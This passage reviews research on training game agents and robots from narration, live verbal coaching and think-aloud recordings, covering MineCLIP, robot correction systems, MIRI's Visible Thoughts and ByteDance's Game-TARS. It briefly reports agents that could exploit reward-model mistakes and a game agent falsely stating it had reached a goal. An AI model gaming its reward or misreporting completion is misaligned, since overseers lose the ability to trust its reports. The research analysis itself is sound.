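Commentary is more useful when a game gives little feedback during play. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player may make thousands of decisions before winning or losing. *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (Waytowich, Barton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether narration could supply extra reward in a smaller version of the game. The agent in this version earns points only for producing soldiers called marines, and it must build supply depots and barracks first.

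The narration was a fixed list of five directive remarks: "select a worker unit", "build a supply depot", "build the marine barracks", "click on the barracks" and "train a marine unit". The researchers wrote the list in advance, and nobody watched or spoke while the agent played.

The system needed a way to tell when the agent had carried out a command. An earlier paper, Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*, describes a model that turns both a command and a game state into lists of 256 numbers. Training brings the two lists close together if the state satisfies the command and pushes them apart if it doesn't. For each pair, the model tries to minimize

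(d − y)²

where d is the distance between the lists, and y is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for any other. If a newly built depot is at a distance of 0.3 from "build a supply depot", the error is 0.09. The researchers counted any distance below 0.5 as a match, and the model was right for 80.4% of test examples.

The training examples came from a program that played at random. Hand-written rules then picked out the states that satisfied each command, for instance by checking whether the number of pixels showing supply depots had increased. Waytowich and colleagues decided that having people watch games and mark these moments would take too much effort.

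In the main experiment, the agent worked through the commands in order. Each time the model detected that the current command was satisfied, the agent received extra reward and moved on to the next one. The researchers compared this agent with one that received extra reward directly from the hand-written rules and one that received only the game's own reward.

The agent without extra reward produced about 10 to 12 marines per game early in training, then fell to about five. The agent rewarded by the rules reached 30 to 35 within 10 million steps and stayed there. The narration agent produced fewer at first, 25 to 30, but kept improving and overtook the rule-rewarded agent after about 70 million of the 90 million steps. When the researchers reworded the commands, for example changing "build" to "construct", a newly trained agent still reached about 25 to 30.

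This is good evidence that breaking a long task into named steps helps an agent learn. It is weaker evidence for narration, because the model learned what the commands meant from the same hand-written rules that rewarded the other agent, so the words added no new information about how to play. The narration agent also received the model's 256-number lists as input, which the other agent didn't have, and this may explain why it finished ahead. The rewording test does show that language has a practical benefit, since a person could phrase a command slightly differently without anyone writing a new rule.

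### Learning what words look like from Minecraft videos

Minecraft has no fixed goal, so it is hard to write a reward for everything a player might want to do. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to learn one from narrated Minecraft videos on YouTube. They collected more than 730,000 videos, totalling 33 years, with 2.2 billion words of transcripts. Most of the speakers were describing their own play rather than someone else's. Some probably recorded their narration afterwards, and the collection doesn't separate this from live speech.

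From these videos, the researchers took 640,000 clips of 16 seconds, each paired with the words spoken at the time. They used them to train MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches a piece of video. Its training objective, called InfoNCE, asks the model to pick the right text for each clip from a group of candidates. In its basic form, if the right text has a score of s₁ and the others have scores of s₂ to s_N, the model gives the right text a probability of

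p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N))

and training minimizes −log p. Suppose a clip shows a player milking a cow, and the model gives "now I'll milk this cow" a score of 2, "time to dig down" a score of 1 and "there's the ocean" a score of 0. The probability of the right text is 0.67 and the penalty is 0.41. Raising the first score to 4 would increase the probability to 0.94 and reduce the penalty to 0.07. With only two candidates, this is the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model for preference labels, but no annotator has to make a choice, because the timing of the speech supplies the answer.

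The agent then received a goal in words, such as "milk a cow", and MineCLIP rewarded it according to how well its last 16 frames of play matched the goal. Fan and colleagues compared this with a detailed hand-written reward that used hidden information from the game, and with a reward for success alone. In these eight tasks, the MineCLIP agents also received the reward for success.

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Success only |
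|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The average success rate was about 37% with MineCLIP, 45% with the hand-written reward and 7% when only success was rewarded. Fan and colleagues called the first two comparable because the difference was not statistically significant, but with only eight tasks and large differences between training runs, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. MineCLIP's improvement over rewarding success alone is much clearer. An ordinary image-and-text model not trained on Minecraft videos produced no successes in any task, which suggests that the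 narrated videos were an important part of the result.

The researchers also tested four tasks for which they had no hand-written measure of success, such as finding an ocean and laying a carpet. Agents trained with the main version of MineCLIP had success rates between 33% and 98%, but the researchers also used MineCLIP to judge success. Its judgments had closely matched people's on 200 sample attempts per task. Still, an agent that had learned to exploit a mistake in the reward would have looked successful, because the same mistake would have affected the score.

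MineCLIP shows that a large collection of commentary can teach a model even without evaluative remarks. A player who says "now I'll milk this cow" doesn't say whether they milked it well, but many such sentences can teach a model what milking a cow looks like. Tung and colleagues did something similar with ten minutes of careful narration about cups and bottles, whereas MineCLIP used a vast amount of untidy speech from strangers.

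### What later game agents use

Later researchers used MineCLIP's reward more cautiously. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) describes an agent that averaged the score over 50 steps, subtracted 21, replaced negative results with zero and multiplied the rest by 0.005. An average score of 25 would earn only 0.02, compared with a reward of 1 for obtaining the target item. The agent received this small reward only when the score reached a new high for the episode, so it couldn't keep earning reward by repeating the same movement. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) introduced a successor, CLIP4MC, which was trained on a cleaner set of videos and gave a more effective reward.

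Another approach, Video PreTraining (VPT), which appeared at about the same time as MineCLIP, ignores the words and imitates the play. Paid players recorded their actions, and a model trained on the recordings learned to infer actions from video. The model then labelled YouTube videos with likely actions so that an agent could copy the players. The 2023 agent with the cautious reward combined the two methods by using MineCLIP to fine-tune VPT policies. An agent trained this way can learn how to move by imitation and learn which result the user asked for from a model of the narration.

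### The missing live commentator

Nearly all the commentary in these experiments was written or recorded before the agent started learning. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026, if any, seem to have an agent learn a game from a person commenting live. The Atari study by Knierim and colleagues came close. One player said "yes" and "no" during play, but the agent learned from the recording later.

Recent research on live game commentary has mostly been about automating the commentator. *MOBA-VL* (2026) describes a model that watches a fast team game and decides every second whether to speak. Its training rewards it for covering the important events and penalizes it for repeating itself or talking for longer than a human commentator did. *StreamDuo* (2026) pairs a commentator model with a second model that looks up unfamiliar characters and objects in the game's wiki, so it can comment on games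 it has not seen before. Neither system was built to teach an agent, though models like these could one day watch an agent practise for far longer than any person would.

Recorded commentary also leaves out much of what an untrained agent does. It covers how people play, whereas an untrained agent may spend hours walking into walls or hitting the ground beside a cow. Few YouTube players narrate mistakes like these, so collecting more recordings may not fill the gap. A live commentator would see the agent's mistakes and could respond to them.

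## How does spoken coaching change what a robot does?

Researchers have tested live commentary most directly on robots. In several systems, a person watches a robot work and tells it what to do differently, and the robot adjusts within seconds. Researchers can then train the robot on the same words so that it makes the correction by itself next time. Most of this coaching is instructions such as "move to the left", which a robot can follow without anyone first turning them into a reward.

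### Two policies linked by language

Long tasks are hard for robots because every step is another chance to fail. If packing a bag takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the task only about 35% of the time. If it could notice each failure and try once more with the same odds, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole task about 90%. But something has to notice the failure and choose a sensible way to recover.

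Many robot controllers have two parts. The high-level policy takes in camera images and chooses the next step in words, such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy turns those words and the images into movements. When a person says "move to the left", the controller can pass the words straight to the low-level policy, because they have the same form as the high-level policy's commands. The person's instruction is also an example of what the high-level policy should have chosen at that moment, so it can serve as training data with almost no conversion.

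*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that uses spoken corrections in both ways. RT-H, from about the same time, also learned from corrections in words, but only from a fixed set of movements.

The low-level policy first had to learn what the words meant. Operators controlled a two-armed robot by hand and announced each step just before performing it. Speech recognition turned the recordings into text, and software matched the text to the movements. Because the operators narrated their own work live, the team didn't have to watch hours of video afterwards to label where each step began and ended.

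The operators pressed one foot pedal to announce a new step and another to announce a correction. The researchers could then discard the movements just before each correction, which were probably mistakes, so that the robot wouldn't learn them. They also let the robot try the tasks by itself and noted when an operator wanted to tell it to do something, such as adjust its gripper slightly. Operators then demonstrated those adjustments too. By the time coaching began, the robot had practised many of the corrections it was likely to need.

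### One correction, step by step

Suppose a robot is trying to pick up a sponge, but its gripper comes down to the right of the sponge. The high-level policy chooses a command every four seconds, and its latest command is "pick up the sponge". An observer says "stop" and then "move to the left". These words temporarily replace that command. The low-level policy receives them with the current camera images and moves the gripper over the sponge.

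The system also saves the observer's words with the images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for reaction time. It doesn't need to save the movement, because the low-level policy does not change. After a round of coaching, the researchers retrain the high-level policy on the new examples together with the original data.

The high-level policy chooses a command by scoring how well each one fits the recent images. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula that MineCLIP used to match speech to Minecraft clips, and training raises the probability of the command that the person gave. Suppose the gripper is beside the sponge and there are only three commands. "Pick up the sponge" scores 3, while "move to the left" and "open the gripper wider" both score 0. If the person says "move to the left", that command has a probability of about 0.05, and the training penalty,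 which is the negative natural log of the probability, is 3.1. If retraining raises the command's score to 4, its probability becomes 0.72 and the penalty falls to 0.33. The high-level policy will now choose "move to the left" by itself when it receives similar images.

This is a version of DAgger, a training method in which a robot acts by itself, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into, and the robot retrains on those examples. The expert usually has to supply movements, often by taking over the controls, but here only has to say a sentence.

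### What the corrections achieved

Shi and colleagues tested the system on three tasks that needed both arms. In the first, the robot packed a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, with about two millimetres to spare around the tape holder. In the second, it scooped ingredients such as almonds and banana chips into a bag to make trail mix. In the third, it picked up a plate and a sponge and wiped 12 sticky gummy bears off the plate.

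The table shows the robot's success rate before coaching and its gain in percentage points. The first two tasks have separate rates for one, two and three items or ingredients. The third has separate rates for picking up the plate and sponge and for cleaning the plate.

| Task | Success before coaching | Gain with a live coach | Gain after retraining, with no coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
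| Making trail mix | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 85%, 60% | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

Shi and colleagues report that success rates rose by about 20 percentage points after retraining. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so a 20-point gain is only four more successes, and any single result could be partly due to luck. The overall pattern is more convincing because success rose at every stage of all three tasks.

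The robot needed little coaching data compared with the original data. For packing the bag, the operators had recorded 41,517 steps, and three rounds of coaching added 2,028. Across the three tasks, the coaching data was 4% to 11% of the size of the original data.

The corrections seem to have taught the robot when to use skills it already had. The original data included many recoveries from mistakes, but the high-level policy rarely chose one before coaching. Afterwards, it issued commands such as "open the gripper wider" before the robot retried a grasp, or "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. In the plate-cleaning task, it more often chose to wipe a particular side, and the robot covered more of the surface.

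The robot's performance depended on both which commands it received and when it received them. When the researchers replaced the high-level policy with a fixed list of the best commands in the best order, performance fell to as much as 30 points below that of the uncoached robot, because the list couldn't respond to mistakes.

Even with a live coach, the robot failed often, and the retrained robot did nearly as well as the coached one. The researchers concluded that further progress would require improving the low-level policy. Telling the robot to turn its gripper won't help if it can't turn it precisely enough to fit the tape holder into the bag.

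The coaches had no background in computer science or robotics research, which is encouraging for home use. But they came from the same pool of operators who recorded the training data, so they probably knew which phrases the robot could follow. A new user might use phrases that weren't in that data.

### Changing the movements themselves

*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents OLAF, a system that uses corrections to change a robot's movements, not just its choice of steps. An observer watches a robot arm while it is moving and presses a button to stop it when it seems certain to fail. Once the arm has stopped, the observer types a correction, such as telling it to move left to reach the tomato sauce.

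OLAF assumes that the mistake happened in the last second or two before the stop, since people take about that long to notice and react. It gives the language model GPT-4 the positions of the robot and the objects, the observer's correction and a list of small movements. GPT-4 picks the movement that best fits the correction. OLAF adds this movement to each of the robot's actions in that window, and the robot trains on the revised record by behaviour cloning.

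In one of the paper's examples, the robot's hand is at position (21, 3, 90) and the robot has to pick up a nut at (−11, 13, 83). The correction is "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." GPT-4 can choose to move the hand 20 units in either direction along any axis, or to rotate it. Moving −20 along the first axis cuts the distance to the nut from about 34 units to 17, and no other move brings the hand closer. After training on the revised record, the robot should head towards the nut from the start.

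OLAF teaches a robot to avoid a mistake, whereas most corrections in *Yell At Your Robot* teach it to recover from one. A query to GPT-4 took between one and five seconds, far too long for controlling each movement, so OLAF used it only between attempts, and a correction can't help during the current one. OLAF also needed the positions of the objects as numbers. The simulator supplied these exactly, but for the real robot a separate program had to estimate them.

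To test how much the words contributed, Liu and colleagues compared robots trained on the same attempts but with different revisions. The four simulated tasks included putting a can in its place and using a coffee machine.

| How the attempts were revised | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No revision | 46.0% |
| By GPT-4, without the observer's words | 55.4% |
| By GPT-4, with short corrections such as "Move closer to the cup" | 57.4% |
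| By GPT-4, with detailed corrections that gave a direction | 63.8% |

Detailed corrections raised the average success rate by nearly 18 points, but more than half of that gain appeared without the observer's words. Once the observer's stop had marked when things went wrong, GPT-4 could often work out a better movement from the task and the positions alone. With the coffee machine, success rose from 16.0% to 45.3% without the observer's words and to 51.0% with detailed ones. Short corrections added only about two points to the average, which is discouraging for live coaching because people in a hurry tend to keep their corrections short.

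Words also add less when a person can take over the controls. Sirius, a method that learns from such takeovers without words, averaged 87.4% on the same four tasks, and adding OLAF raised this to 88.3%. On a real robot, OLAF raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% in one task and from 52.9% to 70.6% in another. However, the observer also took over the controls in those tests, and OLAF was compared with plain imitation of the same data, a weaker method than Sirius.

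OLAF would be most useful where nobody can steer the robot arm by hand. Most homes lack the equipment for that, but nearly everyone can tell a robot which way to move.

### When a remark isn't a command

People often correct a robot without giving it a direct command like "move to the left." If someone says "that's not trash" while a robot is clearing the table, the robot has to infer that it should put the bowl it is holding back down. In *Yell At Your Robot*, the observer's words went directly to the low-level policy, which had no way to make that inference.

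In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a high-level policy takes in the user's remark together with the camera images and outputs a simple command for the low-level policy. It does this once a second, and also immediately after the user speaks. Because it has the images, it can work out what a word like "that" refers to.

Training this policy required many remarks paired with suitable responses. The researchers took recordings of robots that people had controlled by hand and divided them into steps of one to three seconds. They gave a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, a scene and the step that came next, such as picking up a KitKat. The model generated a remark that a user might have made to prompt that step, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" The training remarks were therefore artificial, but people made the remarks used in the tests.

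The tests involved clearing a table, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task. An evaluator who didn't know which system was running checked whether each command fitted both the user's request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average over 40% higher than that of GPT-4o, a much larger model that had not been trained on robot data. When trained without the invented remarks, Hi Robot's high-level policy tended to ignore clarifications and add forbidden ingredients such as pickles.

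The researchers also had an expert type the commands in place of the high-level policy. The low-level policy then carried out the tasks almost perfectly. A year earlier, the packing robot had often failed even with a live coach. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that as low-level policies improve, understanding what people want becomes harder than carrying it out.

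Hi Robot responds to a user's remarks but doesn't learn from them, so a user who says "that's not trash" about a bowl one evening will have to say it again the next evening.

### Coaching sessions as training data

Hi Robot came from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot policies and has since used coaching sessions to train larger models. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for a two-armed wheeled robot that tidies kitchens and bedrooms. To improve how the model chose steps, expert users guided the robot live through whole tasks, choosing one short command at a time, such as "pick up the plate". The robot carried out each command with movements it had already learned.

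These sessions made up only about 11% of the examples used to train the model to choose steps for the wheeled robot, but without them performance was significantly worse in test rooms that were not in the training data.

A likely reason is that coaching covers situations that other data doesn't. The other examples came from recordings of robots that people had labeled, and in many of those recordings a person was controlling the robot. In a coaching session, the robot moves by itself and makes mistakes, and the expert has to choose a sensible next step from wherever it ends up. DAgger has the same advantage over ordinary demonstrations.

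The experiment doesn't prove this, because it removed the coaching sessions without replacing them with an equal number of other examples. Part of the decline may come from having less data.

The full model also performed better than a version in which an expert chose the steps live, which was meant to show the best performance possible with the same low-level policy. Black and colleagues don't explain the result, but the model may have learned which commands the robot carries out most reliably, while a person may choose steps that make sense to people. A coach's choices are useful examples, but they don't set an upper limit on what the robot can learn.

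Another version of the model came second, ahead of the human expert. It had trained on the same examples but didn't choose steps in words while working. Learning to predict the steps had apparently improved its movements too.

### Learning to use an air fryer

The tidying robot's coaches helped with familiar kinds of household task. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested whether coaching could teach a robot tasks for which they had recorded no demonstrations, including cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. These tasks had several stages and could take up to five minutes.

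Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post about the same model, describes how the robot learned to use the air fryer. Given only the request "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it did only part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person guided it step by step, with commands such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

The researchers used the commands from several coached attempts to fine-tune a high-level policy. Across five new tasks, the robot then performed roughly as well without a coach as it had with one. Nobody had to steer the robot's arms to record new demonstrations, which is usually the slow part of teaching a robot.

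The company's earlier models did very poorly with the same kind of coaching, because they couldn't follow the commands well enough. The packing robot had reached the same limit in 2024. Coaching can only combine movements that the low-level policy can already produce from verbal commands, and π0.7 could produce many more of them.

It is hard to tell how new the tasks were. After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some related data from a public collection. The model had also trained on images and text from the web, which probably helped it recognize the appliance. So the robot was combining familiar movements in a new order more than it was learning new ones. Ai and colleagues report success rates of about 60% to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar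 tasks.

It is also unclear whether the robot learned to respond to mistakes or just learned the order of the steps. The researchers scored the air fryer task by whether it opened the fryer, picked up the sweet potato, put it in and closed the fryer. These steps come in much the same order each time, so a policy that had memorized the order could do well. Comparing the policy with a fixed list of commands, as was done for the packing robot, would help settle this.

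### When feedback makes a robot worse

The successes so far involved robots that had trained on the kinds of words their coaches used. But in *RoboThink*, an AI agent's feedback made a policy worse if the policy had not trained on such feedback. The researchers had added a small hidden error to every movement command in a simulator, which made the robot's hand keep drifting to one side. The agent gave feedback on this error, such as "push right, slightly".

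In one test, adding the feedback to the instruction cut the success rate from 0.42 to 0.16. The extra words changed how the policy moved, but it moved the same way whatever they said. A person coaching this robot might see its behaviour change after each remark and wrongly assume that it had understood.

A policy can learn to ignore instructions even when its training data is full of them. Ai and colleagues point out that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, the policy can predict the robot's movements from the images alone, without using the instruction. They tested this with a robot whose training data always showed trash going into the bin and dishes into a tub. When they asked for trash in the tub and dishes in the bin, π0.7 did much better than earlier models from the same company, which struggled.

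*RoboThink* prevents this problem by showing the policy the same scene with different feedback. Suppose the policy plans to move the hand by 0.30, and the agent estimates that a hidden error is adding 0.10. The training target is the plan minus the estimated error, or 0.20. Another example has the same images and plan, but its feedback describes an error of −0.05, so the target is 0.35. Because only the feedback differs, the policy has to use the words to predict the right target. About half of the training examples had their feedback swapped in this way, and another tenth had no feedback.

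One part of the policy predicts how the scene will develop, and another turns that prediction into movement. The researchers gave the feedback only to the second part, because giving it to the first distorted the predictions. With this training, the policy followed the feedback and moved the opposite way when the feedback was reversed.

Even a clear instruction may fail if the robot is already partway through the wrong task. When the researchers let a policy start on the wrong task and then gave it the correct instruction, it completed the right task in only 7% of episodes. By then, the robot might be holding the wrong object in a position that its training had never covered. This is a serious problem for live coaching because corrections nearly always come after the robot has started to go wrong.

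*RoboThink* deals with this by having the robot reverse its recent movements with its gripper open before it starts on the new instruction. With this step, the robot completed between 91% and 100% of requests that had been misheard or that the user had changed. Reversing works well if the robot has picked up the butter instead of the milk, but it can't undo a spill.

Robots can also fail when a coach phrases an instruction indirectly. The policies in *RoboThink* could follow "turn on the stove" but often misinterpreted "the stove needs to be on now". Ai and colleagues found a similar weakness in their company's earlier models, which could pick up "the spoon" but did much worse with requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". π0.7 handled these requests better, and improved further when another model first generated a picture of the intended result. Until robots can reliably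 handle varied wording, either the coach has to learn which phrasings work or another model has to translate, as in Hi Robot.

### Can a model replace the coach?

Older models were poor at coaching robots. In *Yell At Your Robot*, GPT-4V generated an instruction to lower the gripper when it was already touching the table. GPT-4o did no better in the Hi Robot tests, where it once produced the instruction "pick up bermuda triangle". In the *π0.5* experiments, GPT-4 performed worst of all the methods for choosing steps.

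Newer models are much better at coaching. In *RoboThink*, the coach was usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It checked on the robot after each of the first three short bursts of movement and then after every fourth. The robot stood still for about eight seconds during each check. The feedback training needed no comments from people, and a policy trained with one model as its coach could also work with others. The improvement extended to two-armed robots, whose success rate on 50 simulated tasks rose from 0.12 to 0.74 when the hidden error was the same in every episode and from 0.31 to 0.56 when it varied.

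Coaching the robot also worked better than having the same model control it directly. In episodes with the constant error, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 53% of the time when it controlled the robot by itself and 87% of the time when it coached a trained policy. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model from OpenAI, reached 78% by itself but took about two minutes per success, compared with 55 seconds for the coached policy. The coach only has to detect what is going wrong, while the policy handles the fast movements.

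These results show that a model can replace a human coach for some faults, but the hidden error was especially well suited to a model. The error stayed the same throughout an episode, and the model received a table comparing the movements the policy commanded with those the hand made, while a human observer would have to judge the drift by eye. A person might have the advantage when a bag tangles around a gripper, which is easy to see but doesn't show up clearly in a table of movements. The tests took place in simulators and didn't compare the model with a human coach.

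The model also relied on people to say what they wanted. When the robot misheard a request for milk and reached for the cream cheese, the model could detect the movement, but it could correct the mistake only because it had access to the user's actual request.

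## What do agents gain from people who think aloud?

Coaches tell a robot what to do, and the operators who trained the packing robot announced each step before performing it. Such remarks rarely explain why a step is right. People who think aloud while doing the task can supply the reasons. Researchers hope that agents trained on these thoughts will choose better in unfamiliar situations and be easier to understand.

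A recording of someone's actions leaves out their reasons. If a person booking a train ticket skips the 9:10 and clicks on the 9:40, they may have wanted a cheaper ticket or a later start, or they may have known that the 9:10 goes to the wrong station. An agent that copies the click could infer any of these reasons, or it could learn to click on the second train in every list.

Someone who watches the recording and adds a reason afterwards already knows which train the person chose, so they could pick anything on the screen that justifies the choice. "The 9:40 is cheaper" may be true, but it would teach the agent the wrong rule if the person chose that train for a different reason.

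The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent from the Chinese technology company ByteDance that operates computers through their screens. In a pilot study, its developers tried adding reasons to recorded actions, but found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotators had been thinking. So they asked annotators to think aloud instead.

### Early attempts to collect thoughts

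The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tried to collect thoughts on a large scale. In November 2021, it announced the Visible Thoughts Project and offered more than $1 million for the work (MIRI, 2021). Authors were to write text adventures in which a player types actions and a game master describes what happens. Before each passage, they also had to write what the game master was thinking.

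In MIRI's sample story, a new student at a magical academy hears a distant shout. The game master decides that it came from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie. The student's roommate would recognize the voice but wouldn't know about the zombie, so the game master has the roommate say that it sounded like Morven and hope that the academy doesn't catch fire.

Authors could write these thoughts at their own pace, so they were under less pressure than someone who speaks while acting. But MIRI wanted the thoughts to help produce the story, not to explain it afterwards. It planned for about 250 words of thoughts with each 50-word passage of story. A hundred stories would have contained about 30 million words and taken roughly 20 years of combined work.

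MIRI planned to train a model in two parts. One part would predict the next thought from the story so far, and the other would predict the next passage from the story and that thought. The same objective works for an agent if an action takes the place of the passage. Write s for the situation, r for the recorded thought and a for the recorded action. Training then minimizes

−log P(r | s) − log P(a | s, r)

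The first term penalizes failing to predict the thought, and the second penalizes failing to predict the action once the thought is known. Thought Cloning, a 2023 method by Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune, used a similar objective to train an agent in a simple simulated world of rooms, doors and keys. A program generated the thoughts, so the experiment tested the objective but not the value of human speech.

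MIRI mainly wanted a model that people could understand. An untrained reader should be able to predict the story from the thoughts, and someone who disliked a plot development should be able to change it by editing the thoughts.

The project never got that far. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed it in May 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that it had not obtained the dataset it wanted or found someone who could build an organization to produce one. Machine learning had also changed, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. The closure shows that written thoughts are hard to collect in bulk, but it isn't evidence about whether they help a model.

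Speech is much quicker to collect. In September 2023 the British self-driving company Wayve released LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving. Wayve trained it on recordings of expert drivers who commented as they drove. Users could also ask it questions such as "Why did you slow down?" The Decoder reported that, by Wayve's own measure, LINGO-1 was 60% as accurate as human drivers. It had trained only on UK data and sometimes gave wrong answers.

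LINGO-1 described driving but didn't control a car, so "because of the cyclist" might be a sensible reason to slow down even if the system controlling the car had reacted to something else. Wayve designed its successor, LINGO-2, to connect the commentary to the driving. According to Automotive World, it predicts a driving path and comments on its decisions. In April 2024, Wood reported in *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* that Wayve had tested it on public roads. Using one model for both tasks means the words can influence the driving, but doesn't guarantee that they match it.

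### Turning speech into training data

ByteDance used think-aloud recordings on a much larger scale to train Game-TARS, an agent that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers recorded players' screens, voices, and keyboard and mouse input at the same time (*Game-TARS*, 2025).

The players had to explain their thinking at three or more important moments per minute. The recordings divide play into actions of 50 to 100 milliseconds, so three thoughts per minute would mean one for every 200 to 400 actions. The researchers didn't want a thought for every action, since a player who holds down a key to run across a field isn't making a new decision with each one. They also required a planning thought at the start of each recording and a summary at the end.

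Speech recognition turned the audio into text, and a language model then removed noise and made the reasoning more consistent. This editing makes the text easier to learn from, but it may remove hesitations that showed a player was unsure.

The researchers next matched the actions to the right video frames, because small delays in the recording system made the logged actions arrive late. If the cursor moved in frame 101, for example, the log might place the mouse movement at frame 103. A model trained on this recording would see the cursor move before it had to predict the movement. It could learn to work out what the player had just done, as VPT's labelling model did on purpose with Minecraft videos, but not what to do next. The researchers used a vision model to track the cursor in each frame, compared the cursor's path with the logged mouse movements, and shifted the actions to the correct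 frames.

Finally, the researchers moved each thought to the later action that best matched its meaning. For example, a player might say "I'm nearly dead, I need food" while running, then open their inventory two seconds later. The thought would move to just before the inventory opens. If it stayed where it was spoken, the agent might learn that needing food is a reason to keep running. But moving a thought can also place it next to an action that it seems to explain but didn't cause, which is a milder form of the problem with reasons added afterwards.

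UI-TARS-2's developers applied a similar process to ordinary computer use. Their recording tool ran in the background on annotators' own computers while they worked as usual. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices tackled unfamiliar ones by exploring, making mistakes and searching the web. The novices' thoughts may be especially useful to an agent that gets stuck, because an expert who never gets lost has no reason to explain how to recover.

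Language models rewrote the transcribed speech as coherent reasoning, and software varied the wording and added detail. The agent therefore learned from an edited version of what people had said.

In a later stage, the latest version of UI-TARS-2 suggested actions at each decision and gave its reasoning. An annotator could accept a suggestion or replace it with a better thought and action. Like robot coaching, this provided guidance for situations that the agent had reached by itself. It also let people correct a bad reason before the agent acted on it.

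UI-TARS-2 outperformed its predecessor on every test reported for both. But its training had also changed in many other ways, including much more reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't show how much the spoken thoughts contributed.

### How much did speech help Game-TARS?

Think-aloud recordings were the largest source of game data for Game-TARS, supplying 127 billion tokens (the small units into which a model divides text and images) from about 500 games. Recordings of actions alone supplied 61 billion, and recordings with reasons that language models wrote later supplied 45 billion.

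The recordings had two weaknesses. Many thoughts, whether spoken by players or written by language models, were too abstract to guide the next action. For example, "I should get stronger" doesn't specify which key to press. Some players also stopped playing while they talked, so many of their thoughts were paired with inaction, and an agent that copies these recordings may learn to wait after thinking.

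In the last stage of training, the researchers replaced many of the thoughts with new ones. They found moments when the agent predicted the wrong action without thinking, and had it generate a thought and then an action at each one. They kept the thought only if the action matched the player's. A language model then made these thoughts clearer and more concise.

This filter tests only whether a thought leads to the right action, so a thought can pass even if it wasn't the player's reason. Suppose a player turns left at a fork because they heard an enemy on the right. If the agent generates "the treasure is probably on the left" and then turns left, its thought passes, even though the same thought could lead it to an enemy at the next fork.

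The researchers compared three ways of using thoughts while playing. In the table, the racing result is the time to reach the first checkpoint, so lower is better.

| When the agent thinks | Minecraft success | Doom reward | Racing time | 2048 score | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 s | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 s | 986 | 68 |
| At selected moments | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 s | 924 | 37 |

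Selective thinking worked best in Minecraft and the racing game. In the number puzzle 2048, where every move needs planning, thinking at every step was slightly better. Thinking didn't help in the shooting game Doom, where the agent has to react quickly. Besides causing delay, frequent thinking led the agent to state falsely that it had reached a goal and stop too early.

Adding 200 billion tokens from other games to the training data raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding general images, text and records of other kinds of agents raised it to 72%. More than 90% of recorded actions repeated the previous one, so the agent could score well by copying its last action without any reason for it. To counter this, the researchers gave an action full weight in training when it differed from the one before, and halved the weight with each repetition after that. Accuracy on actions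 that weren't repeats rose from 12% to 39%, although overall accuracy fell from 59% to 47%.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the spoken thoughts. The comparison of thinking styles used an agent that had learned from both people's and models' reasons, and the test of extra data also increased the number of games. The researchers had earlier trained an agent on the different kinds of recording one after another, and it did worse than one trained on a mix of them. That comparison tested the order of training, so it doesn't show whether the speech helped.

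A better test would be to train the same agent on the same recordings three times: with the players' words, with model-written reasons for the same actions, and with no reasons. If the agent did much better with the players' words than with the model-written reasons, that would show that it's worth asking people to speak.

### Reasons reconstructed from footage

Lumine, another ByteDance agent, shows that reconstructed thoughts can be useful. It plays Genshin Impact, a large adventure game, in real time (*Lumine*, 2025). It trained first on 1,731 hours of people's play and then on 200 hours with written instructions. The final stage used only 15 hours of play, all from the first mission of the main story, and about 15,000 written thoughts.

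Experienced players wrote these thoughts while reviewing footage of other people's play. They received ten-second clips and a log of each player's actions. At important decisions, they wrote a first-person thought about what had just happened, what the current situation was and what to do next. Each thought had to come before the action it explained and sound like a natural inner voice.

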